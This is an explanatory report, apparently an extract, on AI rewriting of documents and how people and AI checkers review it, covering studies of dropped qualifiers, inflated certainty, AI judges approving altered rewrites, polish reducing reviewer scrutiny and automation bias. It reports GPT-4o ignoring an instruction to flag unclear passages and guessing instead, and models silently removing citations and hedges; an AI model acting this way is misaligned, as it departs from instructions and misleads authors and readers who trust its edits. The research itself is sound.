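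These results don't establish how well current models revise finished writing. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) includes a small blind test of GPT-6 Astra in which four people read 20 scientific paragraphs. The test compared two AI rewrites with each other, not with the originals. Readers answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the questions were too easy to show any difference in comprehension.

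### Second-language writers and plain-language versions

The case for AI revision is strongest when the writer has good material but lacks the command of English that readers expect. *Does ChatGPT enhance equity for global health publications?* (August, Gray and colleagues, 2026) cites research that scientists writing in English as a second language spend 30 to 51 percent more time on a paper than native speakers do. Journals also reject papers for poor English, and many authors can't afford an editor, so without AI their papers may not be edited at all.

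August and colleagues took eight paragraphs from draft papers by two Ugandan health researchers and compared the edits of a professional copy editor with those of the University of Michigan's private version of GPT-4o, which they tested in October 2024. They then judged each change intended to improve readability:

| Editor | Changes | Better | Neutral | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 51 | 20 | 12 |
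| Human copy editor | 21 | 19 | 1 | 1 |

Ninety percent of the human editor's changes counted as improvements, compared with 61 percent of the AI's. But the AI made more than twice as many improvements in total, so an author who could keep only the good changes would have gained more from the AI.

Finding the changes that made the text worse takes time and skill. The AI returned its edits almost at once, while the copy editor needed about four hours for each full manuscript, but the researchers spent about half an hour per paper producing a document that showed the AI's changes. A writer who is unsure of their English may also struggle to spot the 12 harmful changes. The people with the most to gain from a rewrite may therefore be the least able to check its style, though they know best whether its facts are right.

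Some of the damage went beyond style. The AI removed ten pieces of key information from one of the papers, including citations and a reference to a table. The prompt also told it to point out unclear passages and leave them alone, but it flagged none, while the human editor flagged seven. The percentages are only a rough guide, because the sample is very small and the judges don't seem to have been blind to which editor made each change, but whether citations are missing isn't a matter of taste.

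A rewrite can also help by putting text into plain language. *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) had language models rephrase answers that physicians had written. The new versions were easier to read and more supportive in tone, and the paper reports that they kept the original meaning. In one collection of medical answers, the proportion rated as caring rose from 7.8 percent to 76.5 percent with two of the models. These scores don't measure whether patients understood the advice better or acted on it correctly. A warm tone may also be wrong for an answer that needs to alarm the reader.

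### What professional writers changed in AI prose

A rewrite adds the model's own prose to a person's text, so the usual faults of that prose matter too. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) turned published paragraphs into writing instructions and had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.1 write a new paragraph from each instruction. They then paid 18 professional writers to edit the new paragraphs. The resulting LAMP corpus has 1,057 AI paragraphs and 8,035 edits, or about eight per paragraph. About 80 percent of the published paragraphs were literary fiction, and the rest were essays, travel writing, food writing and advice.

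The writers sorted their edits into seven faults. The most common were awkward wording (28 percent of the edits), poor sentence structure (20 percent), unnecessary explanation (18 percent) and cliché (17 percent). The others were purple prose (overly ornate writing), a lack of specific detail, and inconsistent tenses. All three models had these faults, in similar proportions, even though the prompt had told them to avoid clichés and ornamental language.

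The researchers then tested whether a model could do the editing. It marked the weak phrases and then rewrote them, guided by examples of the writers' edits. Twelve of the writers ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs from best to worst, without knowing which was which. The professionally edited version had an average rank of about 1.5, the AI-edited version 1.99 and the unedited one 2.51. AI editing therefore improved the AI prose about half as much as professional editing did. All twelve judges had edited paragraphs for the corpus, though not the ones they ranked, so the rankings may partly reflect a shared taste.

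In half of the paragraphs, a professional had already marked the weak phrases for the model. The marks made no difference to its average rank. Its difficulty was in writing something better, so an author who marks weak sentences for an AI to fix may still have to write the replacements.

The models were weakest at adding detail. One sentence in a piece of food writing described a dish served in a single large vessel instead of individual ramekins. The model's edit turned the vessel into a deep-dish pie plate and added a golden crust and silky custard, none of which was in the original sentence. The professionals invented details too. One replaced a vague phrase about unsaid words with a statement that a character hadn't told the others her boyfriend was black. A fiction writer is free to do that, but in a report, replacing "some delays" with "an eleven-day delay" is an improvement only if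 the delay lasted eleven days, and the model has that information only if someone has provided it.

In a follow-up paper, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu trained models on the LAMP edits and had them produce 20 revisions of each draft. A scoring model, also trained on LAMP, then picked the best one. Nine professional writers gave the unedited drafts an average rank of 2.26, a randomly chosen revision 2.09 and the selected revision 1.58 (lower is better). Most of the gain came from choosing among many revisions, since a typical one was only slightly better than the draft.

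General-purpose models were poor at judging which of two texts was better written. GPT-4o agreed with human judges 40.9 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing, and o3, a later OpenAI model, agreed 64.3 percent of the time. The trained scorer agreed 74.3 percent of the time. Asking a chatbot of that period whether its rewrite was an improvement would therefore have been a weak check.

Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and the faults of current models may differ in kind and number. Newer models will probably produce fewer clichés, but they will still lack details that the writer hasn't given them.

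### Whether every rewrite loses something

Sophie Alpert, who works at the technology company Clay, published a policy on AI writing for the company's engineers in June 2026, in *There are no lossless transformations of natural-language text* (Alpert, 2026). In computing, a lossless transformation is one that allows the original to be recovered exactly, as when someone unzips a file. Alpert argues that every rewrite or rephrasing changes a text's meaning, and that information is lost when the rewriter has a less detailed idea of what the author meant than the author does.

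The claim is too strong if taken literally. Correcting "recieve" to "receive" doesn't change a document's meaning, and Alpert's own policy allows engineers to use AI for proofreading. The claim fits heavier edits better. In the study of second-language writers, grammar correction kept much of what was distinctive about the author, while paraphrasing removed most of it.

Human editors also change meaning. About 30 percent of the LAMP writers' edits, excluding deletions, changed the meaning of the passage, although Chakrabarty and colleagues admit that the distinction between preserving and changing meaning is fuzzy. A copy editor, like an AI, has no direct access to what the author meant. If any loss of meaning were enough reason to refuse AI editing, it would also be enough to refuse human editing.

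A draft expresses its author's thinking imperfectly, so a rewrite can depart from the author's words and still bring the reader closer to the author's point. Second-language writers hope for this kind of rewrite. Alpert says that readers will appreciate an author's real thoughts even if the writing is less polished. That is reasonable advice among colleagues, who can ask what an odd sentence means, but it is less helpful to a researcher whose paper a journal may reject for its English before anyone considers the findings.

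The second half of Alpert's argument, about who knows the intended meaning, holds up better. A colleague with a diff of the crash essay could see that "slippery" had become "icy" but couldn't tell which was true. The student could at least say whether anyone had mentioned ice. Similarly, a colleague would have no reason to suspect a fluent, sensible paragraph in favour of further development of self-driving cars, because only the student knows that this isn't the opinion the essay was meant to express.

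A human editor can ask the author for this knowledge, as the copy editor did with the seven unclear passages from the Ugandan papers. GPT-4o had instructions to ask too, but it guessed instead. A developer could train a model to ask, but until a tool does this reliably, the author has to check the revision for guesses.

Under Alpert's policy, engineers must stand behind every idea and sentence in their documents, and they can't answer a question about a puzzling line by saying that an AI wrote it. They may quote AI text that doesn't meet this standard if they label it. If someone has expanded a short prompt into a long document, Alpert suggests sharing the prompt instead.

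Under the policy, writing a document should also take longer than reading it. Most documents have one author and many readers, so unclear writing wastes many people's time. If a vague page takes each of ten readers an extra five minutes, the team loses 50 minutes. An author who spent 20 minutes fixing it would save the team a net 30 minutes.

Alpert also argues that some documents, such as technical specifications and reports on the causes of an outage, exist partly to make someone think the problem through. An engineer who has an AI write one may never form a detailed view of the subject. The engineer can still check the text for errors against other sources, but has no intended meaning to compare it with. Having an AI revise a finished draft carries less of this risk because the author has already thought the problem through.

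Authors can miss errors in an AI's revision of their work, however, because they know what a sentence is supposed to mean and can easily read that meaning into a version that no longer says it. They may also leave in much of the model's style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited AI drafts to match their own way of writing. They removed only 23 percent of the 254 em dashes, which many readers associate with AI, and only occasionally took out words typical of AI text. Some may have been happy with what they left in. Still, an author who wants to keep their own voice will usually find it easier to accept individual changes to their own draft than to put their voice back into the AI's version.

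## Lost qualifiers, and whether an AI checker notices them

A revision can keep an author's subject, facts and tone and still change the claim by dropping a qualifier. Qualifiers such as "may", "often", "roughly" and "in this sample" limit how certain, frequent, precise or general a claim is. Sentences often read more smoothly without them, so a model can easily remove them when it polishes the prose.

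### What a qualifier allows

Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, gives the example of a mineral sample that contains "roughly 1.5 percent water". If an AI editor changes "roughly" to "exactly", the sentence gains a precision that nobody measured. A true value of 1.49 percent fits the original sentence but makes the new one false.

A reviewer can apply the same test to any sentence by looking for a situation that the original allows and the rewrite rules out. If "the supplier may miss the June delivery" becomes "the supplier will miss the June delivery", the rewrite rules out the goods arriving on time. Changing "often" to "always" rules out exceptions in the same way. The reviewer doesn't need to know whether the goods will arrive on time, so the test works even for someone who knows little about the subject, provided they have the original. The test can also find rewrites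 that allow something the original ruled out, such as changing "the valve must stay closed" to "the valve should normally stay closed", which weakens the instruction.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate two ways of overstating a claim. Scope is the range of situations the claim covers, and strength is how firmly it is stated for each of them. Their example is a method that "may improve performance in this basin". Changing "this basin" to "all basins" widens the scope, while writing that the method "substantially and consistently improves performance" raises the strength. A reviewer who looks only for a missing "may" will miss the change in scope.

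### How often models change certainty and scope

Nnamdi and colleagues (2026), whose work Kaliutau cites, call the loss of such qualifiers "epistemic erosion" and report shifts in certainty in clinical, legal and scientific text. The size of the problem depends heavily on the task and on how researchers count cases.

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific texts they summarised. It counted a conclusion as generalised if it applied a finding to a whole category without a word such as "some", put a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action. One abstract reported that a vein procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients with no conventional surgical options. DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option" for these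 patients.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. The summaries by most models had far more, and telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies usually made things worse:

| Model, tested in March 2025 | Generalised summaries, simple request (%) | Told to avoid inaccuracies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

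Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. In a separate comparison using full articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high for AI summaries as for expert summaries written for a medical journal's digest.

A present-tense summary isn't necessarily wrong, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't check whether the evidence supported the broader conclusions. But *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) found that laypeople took unqualified claims, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", to apply more widely than most scientists did, and judged them more credible. A scientist reviewing a summary may therefore approve a sentence that seems cautious enough to other scientists but misleads the public.

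*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied sentence-by-sentence rewriting. Five models changed the expressed certainty of scientific findings in 37.5 to 64 percent of paraphrases and 44 to 75 percent of newspaper versions. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology reports repeatedly, it had raised the certainty of 20 percent of sentences after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. Larger models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed certainty in 56 percent of news rewrites, compared with 75 percent for Haiku, but the full GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version.

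Losing a qualifier is especially risky in medicine, where "possible pneumonia" may call for another scan and "pneumonia" for immediate treatment. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, had three models summarise clinical documents for doctors or rewrite them for patients. Given a plain instruction, the models dropped about half or more of the labelled findings. Of the findings they kept, only 34 to 46 percent had the original level of certainty. Another 38 to 45 percent became definite statements, and at most about 2 percent became more hedged.

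These figures look high next to those of Belem and colleagues, who also tested whole radiology reports and found a change of certainty in only 2 to 5 percent of sentences. Du and colleagues chose documents with many different levels of certainty, and used word lists that were about 82 percent accurate to identify the labelled phrases. About a third of those phrases were firm negatives such as "no pneumonia", so the results don't concern hedges alone. Belem and colleagues relied on an AI judge, a language model that rates other text, and had not fully validated it on whole reports. An organisation therefore can't take a single rate of lost qualifiers from these studies. In both studies, though, most models made claims more certain more often than they made them less certain.

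### Instructions that help, and drift towards caution

A user can ask the model to keep the qualifiers, but the wording of the request matters. Belem and colleagues added instructions one at a time to preserve the meaning, add no unsupported content, and leave the certainty unchanged. Together, the three instructions cut the share of altered scientific paraphrases from 51 to 40 percent. Only the third removed the tilt towards greater certainty, and the remaining changes weakened sentences about as often as they strengthened them. In Du and colleagues' tests, asking models to preserve uncertainty raised the share of correctly preserved findings to between 43 and 63 percent.

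A general demand for accuracy can lead a model to drop qualifiers. Chen and colleagues suggest that hedges and stated conditions look like uncertainty, so the model may treat the demand as a request to sound sure. Whatever the cause, "keep every 'may', 'some' and 'in this study'" is a better instruction than "be accurate".

Other requests can lead models to strengthen or weaken claims. In a preliminary test on invented paragraphs, *Paper Pilot* (2026) asked models to make cautious text "more polished and compelling" for a leading journal. Even when told to stick to the evidence, models added unsupported claims or removed hedges in 60 to 63 percent of the revisions. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* asked models to make paragraphs from published papers hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra softened 38 percent of the claims and retracted another 8 percent, but it added no such caution when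 asked only to polish.

Two PhD students checked a sample of GPT-6 Astra's changes against the full papers. Most of the retractions corrected real overstatements, but most of the added qualifications were of no use to a careful reader. AI reviewers gave the cautious versions higher scores, and the scores fell when the researchers removed only the added qualifications. In a small study, human readers found the cautious versions harder to read. A checker that rates a revision's quality can therefore give a higher score for a change the author didn't want.

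### Eighty passages with one changed qualifier

Comparing every sentence of a rewrite with the original is slow. To save time, a second AI could do it and send a person only the rewrites it rejects. Kaliutau tested this idea in November 2026.

Kaliutau took 80 short passages from a public collection of AI-written text and changed one qualifier in each. Forty of the changes affected possibility or necessity, as when "may" becomes "will". Another 29 affected frequency or quantity, such as "some streams" becoming "all streams", and 11 affected precision. Each altered passage came in a bare version, where the qualifier was the only change, and a broader rewrite, where the model Gemma 4 31B also reworded the other sentences but kept the altered one word for word.

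Four AI judges compared each version with the original, decided whether it preserved the meaning, and gave a short reason. They then judged the broader rewrites again with a checklist added to their instructions. The checklist told them to check every factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and causal claim, as well as the difference between possibility and necessity. It also told them to reject a rewrite whose certainty had changed, even if the gist was the same. Because every passage contained a planted change, every approval was an error:

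| Judge | False approvals, bare change | Broader rewrite | Broader rewrite with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

The totals vary because some judgements failed. Among passages with a usable verdict in both conditions, the broader rewrite raised false approvals by 23 percentage points for GLM, 34 for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 60 for DeepSeek. The checklist then lowered them by 24 points for GLM, 34 for Qwen, 55 for Gemma and 76 for DeepSeek. No judge approved a change on its own and then rejected it in the broader rewrite.

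An AI checker is weakest after heavy rewriting, likely because a changed qualifier is then one difference among dozens rather than the only one. A person has the same difficulty when a diff marks almost the whole page, and this is when they would most like to hand the comparison over.

Some of the errors seemed to come more from the standard the checker applied than from a failure to see the change. One passage began "We often mistake familiarity for understanding", and the altered version said "always". DeepSeek rejected the altered version when that was the only change. It approved a broader rewrite that included the same change, although its reason mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". With the checklist, it rejected that rewrite and cited the change in frequency. The original instructions had asked only about "meaning", which left room to treat an altered qualifier as a detail.

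A checker's reasons are worth reading along with its verdicts, but they don't always help. The reasons for 13 of Qwen's 27 false approvals of broader rewrites included both the old and the new qualifier, but none of the reasons for Gemma's 61 false approvals included both.

### How much the test supports

The checklist cut approvals of flawed rewrites to nearly zero, but the results don't show how often it made judges notice the lost qualifier. A review of 24 of the broader rewrites found a possible second change of meaning in 20 of them, and a judge could have rejected such a passage for that change while missing the planted one. The extra changes don't excuse the approvals without the checklist, because they gave the judges more reasons to object.

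Kaliutau worked alone, and a single annotator chose the changes. The test used one rewriting model and asked each judge for one verdict per version. Only three of the eight comparisons met Kaliutau's preset standards for completeness and controls, although the missing verdicts could not have reversed the direction of any effect. The judges were mid-sized or low-cost models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do much better. Because the errors were planted, the test also can't show how often a real editing tool makes such changes.

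Gemma was both the rewriter and the most lenient judge, so it may have favoured its own prose. That can't be the whole explanation, because it also approved 34 of the bare changes, where it had rewritten nothing. Using a different model as the checker is still a sensible precaution.

The biggest gap is that Kaliutau didn't include any full paraphrases that kept the meaning, so a judge that rejected every paraphrase would have had a perfect score. The only harmless change in the test was to a heading, and GLM rejected even that in 8 of 77 cases when using the checklist.

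*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a strict procedure that accepted an edited text only if two AI judges both approved it. The procedure rejected 84 percent of the edits that people had labelled as failures, but also half of those they had labelled correct. Some of the rejections in the second group may have been justified, because the judges also considered fluency and changes of meaning that the human labels didn't cover.

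Of the edits the two judges accepted, 94 percent were correct, compared with 83 percent of all the edits. Out of 100 edits, 17 of them faulty, the judges would pass about 42 correct ones and 3 faulty ones. They would send about 56 to a person, and roughly three in four of those would be fine. The person would have little more than half the original workload, but would soon learn that most flagged edits are correct and might start approving them without checking carefully. Dropping the second judge would also have been risky. On deliberately planted changes of strength, one of the judges working alone accepted 58 to 68 percent, while the two together accepted at most 18 percent.

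### Overall scores and narrow questions

An overall similarity score is a poor substitute for a comparison of claims. The best general measure that Laban and colleagues tried, a GPT 5.4 judge, accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in DELEGATE-52's harder cases. AI judges also tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents looked much like the originals.

Du and colleagues found the same weakness in BERTScore, a common measure that compares two texts word by word using a language model's representation of each word. The score stayed at about 82 percent under all their conditions, while the share of findings with the right certainty ranged from 34 to 63 percent. An office that accepted rewrites above a fixed score would have treated those with the right certainty the same as those without it.

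Consistent verdicts don't guarantee that a checker will notice a lost qualifier either. Chen and colleagues had seven AI judges assess whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The judges gave the same verdict 94.5 percent of the time when an edit left a claim's reach unchanged, but changed their verdict only 32 percent of the time when an edit extended or reduced it. All seven reacted more to wider scope than to greater strength, so a checker may catch a claim widened to "all basins" but miss one strengthened to "will".

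Narrower questions seem to work better. Belem and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 mini only which of two texts expressed more certainty. They showed it each pair in both orders and counted contradictory answers as ties. Its answers correlated more strongly with the consensus of human annotators than the average annotator's did (0.47 compared with 0.34). The annotators often disagreed with one another, so this was a modest standard to beat.

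Models can also recognise qualifiers that they fail to keep. In Du and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash, when given the plain instruction, preserved the certainty of fewer than half the findings it retained. Yet it correctly classified single phrases into five levels of certainty 78 percent of the time. It ranked two phrases by certainty correctly 86 percent of the time, but five phrases only 48 percent of the time. A separate check that handles a few sentences at a time may therefore recover some of the qualifiers that the rewrite lost.

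### What to ask an AI checker for

The checker would probably help a reviewer most by listing every sentence in the original that has a qualifier beside the matching sentence from the rewrite, and marking those for which it can't find a match. The reviewer then looks for a situation that one sentence allows and the other rules out. Kaliutau likewise recommends keeping the original wording next to the edited sentence where the exact commitment matters. No study in this report has timed this procedure, but it replaces a search through two whole documents with a series of short comparisons.

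The checker's list of lost qualifiers may be incomplete, so an empty list doesn't mean that the document kept them all. For a contract or a discharge letter, someone still has to compare the sentences that state the main commitments with the original, including those the checker passed. The checker also can't settle whether "may" or "will" is right, so someone has to ask the author or look at the evidence.

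An approval can even do harm if it reaches people who don't see the original text. Kaliutau cites a 2014 study of health news, in which 81 percent of stories overstated a causal claim when the university's press release had done so, compared with 18 percent when it hadn't. The study was observational, but its result fits the fact that few readers go back to the source. If a file records only that a rewrite "passed the meaning check", the next reader has no reason to look for a missing "may". A record of which sentences the reviewer compared, with the original wording attached, would let the next reader check.

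## Human reviewers and the AI-polished proposal

An AI checker leaves doubtful cases and the final decision to a person, who usually sees a clean, well-formatted text. In 2026, the workplace software company Atlassian tested whether that clean look makes problems harder to find.

### One proposal in three versions

Atlassian's researchers recruited 950 full-time knowledge workers and analysed responses from 903 after removing suspicious ones. Each person evaluated a colleague's proposal to cut IT support requests by building a self-help website. The researchers had planted two flaws in the proposal. It had no plan for getting employees to use the site, and it measured success by visits, which could rise without support requests falling.

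Participants received one of three versions at random: a rough draft, an AI-polished draft, or the polished draft marked "Status: Early Draft" with a request for feedback. Polishing meant correcting the grammar, adding formatting and replacing plain words with business language. All three versions had the same flaws, so the experiment shows how polish affects whether participants notice an author's own mistakes, not mistakes that an AI introduced.

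Readers of the polished draft were 22 percent less likely than readers of the rough one to flag the missing adoption plan and 15 percent less likely to flag the poor measure of success. They were also 18 percent less willing to give feedback. Yet they spent 62 percent more time on the review and read 31 percent more slowly. If both figures cover the same activity, the polished draft was about 12 to 24 percent longer, so its length explains less than half of the extra time. The business language may have taken effort to read.

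Readers were as willing to give feedback on the polished draft labelled "Early Draft" as on the rough draft. Atlassian says the label almost entirely removes the effect of polish, but does not report how many readers of the labelled version found the flaws.

AI polish sharply reduced detection among people under 30 and among entry-level employees, but made no meaningful difference among managers or people over 45. Managers tend to be older, so these comparisons can't separate the effects of age and experience.

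Atlassian's experiment is good evidence that polish can make a review worse, but weak evidence of how much worse. The percentages are relative changes, and Atlassian doesn't publish the base rates. A fall of 22 percent could mean that detection dropped from 50 readers in 100 to 39, or from 10 to about 8. In the second case, nearly everyone would have missed the flaw even in the rough draft. An AI also coded the written answers, so the results depend on how well it recognised comments that described the flaw.

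### Polish as a sign that the work is finished

Readers of the polished draft were 1.7 times as likely to agree that the author had put in a lot of effort, and 2.5 times as likely to rate the draft as highly finalised. Either impression could discourage criticism, because people may not want to pick apart a colleague's hard work or may assume it's too late to change anything.

The label lowered the share of readers who saw the draft as highly finalised from 37 to 21 percent, while the share who saw high effort rose from 64 to 69 percent. Readers' willingness to criticise still recovered, so respect for the author's effort probably wasn't the main thing holding them back. The request for feedback came with the label and may have helped as much.

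Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* draws on a separate experiment with 961 US workers in March and April 2026, and warns that people who are open about using AI get labelled as lazy. Marking a document as an early draft doesn't seem to carry that penalty.

A reviewer can also be willing to criticise but check the wrong things. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes had hidden defects. Participants often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, partly because they ran generic checks that couldn't reveal them. In the IT proposal, checking the headings and grammar would be generic, but asking whether more visits would mean fewer support requests could expose the flaw.

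Reading habits seem to matter too. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study in which 77 people worked with a language model that gave them plausible misinformation. Those who over-relied on it most tended to copy whole paragraphs and skip reading the task at the start, while those who relied on it less read the task carefully and worked through the material in small steps. The study, *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), used low-risk tasks, and people may read more carefully when a mistake could hurt someone.

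### Following a wrong suggestion

Atlassian's reviewers had no AI recommendation to follow, so automation bias in the strict sense can't explain their results. Automation bias becomes a danger when the AI has supplied the content, such as a figure or a conclusion. Some of the clearest measurements of this bias come from radiology.

For *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A review by Sánchez (2026), *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the share of images that the radiologists rated correctly:

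| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct (%) | Suggestion wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

In the mammography study, experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found that false AI findings strongly swayed inexperienced readers and didn't affect very experienced ones, though it had only 30 such readings per group. This resembles Atlassian's result for managers, but the mammography result is a reason not to rely on seniority alone.

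The mammography figures don't predict how often an office reviewer will accept a wrong sentence, because the suggestions were simulated, 30 percent of those in the main set were wrong, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert, so the problem may be how people take advice in general.

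Telling people about the risk may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

An AI can also mislead a reviewer by failing to flag something. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 percent without prompts to 39 percent with them. The study was small and had an unusually high share of AI errors, but a document reviewer who receives an AI's list of problems faces a similar risk of missing any that aren't on the list.

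Omissions are especially likely to be left off such a list. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, like the missing adoption plan in Atlassian's proposal.

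### When serious errors become rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which reducing the share of images with a target from 50 percent to 1 percent raised the share of missed targets from 7 to 30 percent. Atlassian's participants each read one proposal, so this effect can't explain their results, but it could affect someone who checks AI documents all day.

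*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rarer, people were not consistently better or worse at telling them from harmless items, but they demanded more evidence before saying a target was there. The rarer the targets, the larger this shift. Small studies tended to report the biggest shifts, which suggests that publication bias has inflated the average. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment with 60 people, offers a different explanation, that attention drifts when there is seldom anything to find.

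Suppose documents behaved like the images in the original experiment and a reviewer had 1,000 to check. If 500 contained a serious error, the reviewer would miss 7 percent of those, or 35. If a better model cut the number to ten, the reviewer would miss 30 percent, or three. The better model is clearly worth having, but although errors become 50 times rarer, those that reach readers become only about 12 times rarer. The reviewer also has to read 990 sound documents to catch seven bad ones. If the remaining errors are as severe as the critical failures in DELEGATE-52, the three that get through could do harm, and an organisation relying on a detection rate measured when errors were common would expect fewer of them.

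The experiments used letters, baggage scans and medical images, so the size of the effect in text is unknown. It may be smaller in an office, because document reviewers rarely learn whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger effect when people got this feedback after every item, probably because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, people in some sorting tasks do the opposite and start counting more things as targets. A reviewer who seldom sees a reversed claim might start to flag harmless changes of wording.

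Adding reviewers doesn't always solve the problem. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10 percent of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1 percent of those cells on average. A majority vote among seven students missed even more, because when each person is more likely than not to miss a target, the majority usually misses it too. A team that checks documents should therefore investigate a problem even if only one reviewer flags it, though this will mean more false alarms.

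### Questions before the draft

Kaliutau's checklist made AI judges stricter, but people can tick a box without doing the check. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions that reviewers had to answer before they could continue. For writing tasks, 214 people used an AI that produced a draft and a plan of the steps it would take. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, and another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

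The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding mental effort. Asking both kinds may have been useless or even harmful, so a longer checklist isn't necessarily better. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, which makes their preferences a poor guide to which questions work. For the IT proposal, a question about assumptions would be "How will employees find out about the site?", which would reveal the missing adoption plan.

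Displaying the assumptions may not be enough. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a screen that showed people checking an AI agent's work the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*). Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. Perhaps Ghosh and colleagues' questions worked better because people had to answer them, but the tasks in the two studies were too different to be sure.

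Reviewers could also form their own view before they see the AI's version. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 test questions on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which the model got wrong. People who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. The experiment didn't test whether writing down an answer first would have protected them. Still, before opening a proposal, a manager could easily list what it needs, such as a way to reach users and a measure tied to the goal, and then check the proposal against the list for omissions.

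### Diffs and verification

*Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) tested InkSync, an editing program that shows each AI edit as a diff that the author can accept or dismiss. In the first study, 28 percent of the 200 edited documents contained minor factual errors and 12 percent contained major ones. InkSync therefore also warns the author when an edit adds new information and suggests web searches to verify it.

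In the second study, this verification procedure led people to accept 44 percent fewer inaccurate edits. People who later audited the document with a record of all its AI-generated text identified up to 73 percent of inaccurate edits. The participants were customising sales emails with 2023 models, so the figures may not hold for longer documents or current models. The figures also measure the value of the warnings and searches, not how much the diff contributes by itself.

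A diff would not have helped Atlassian's reviewers much. Both flaws were already in the rough draft, so a comparison with the polished version would have marked hundreds of changed words but neither flaw. Diffs help reviewers find errors that the AI introduced, but reviewers need questions about the content to find an author's own mistakes.

### Planted test errors

Airport security systems sometimes project a fake weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag to test the screener. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such tests also improve detection of real targets. In one experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10 percent of the ordinary displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback, either all or half of which contained a T, raised the share of Ts the students found in the ordinary displays.

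The benefit was narrow. When students had to look for both T and O and the researchers planted only one, detection of the other didn't improve. In a later experiment with eye tracking, planted targets raised overall detection from 68.0 to 75.6 percent, but participants looked first at items that resembled the target planted most often and didn't inspect more of the display. If the same happens with text, planting altered "may"s would help reviewers find altered "may"s but not notice a missing adoption plan. An organisation that tries this should plant several kinds of error, including omissions, and keep them in test copies so that none reaches a reader.

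Further tests suggested that planted targets work by making targets seem more common, rather than through the feedback. Epping and colleagues' field experiment on a medical image-labelling platform also suggests this. Cancerous cells appeared in 20 percent of the real images, and people missed fewer of them when half of the test images contained such cells instead of 20 percent. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses. Document reviewers could likewise estimate the chance of a serious error, which would let them report doubts that wouldn't justify rejecting the document.

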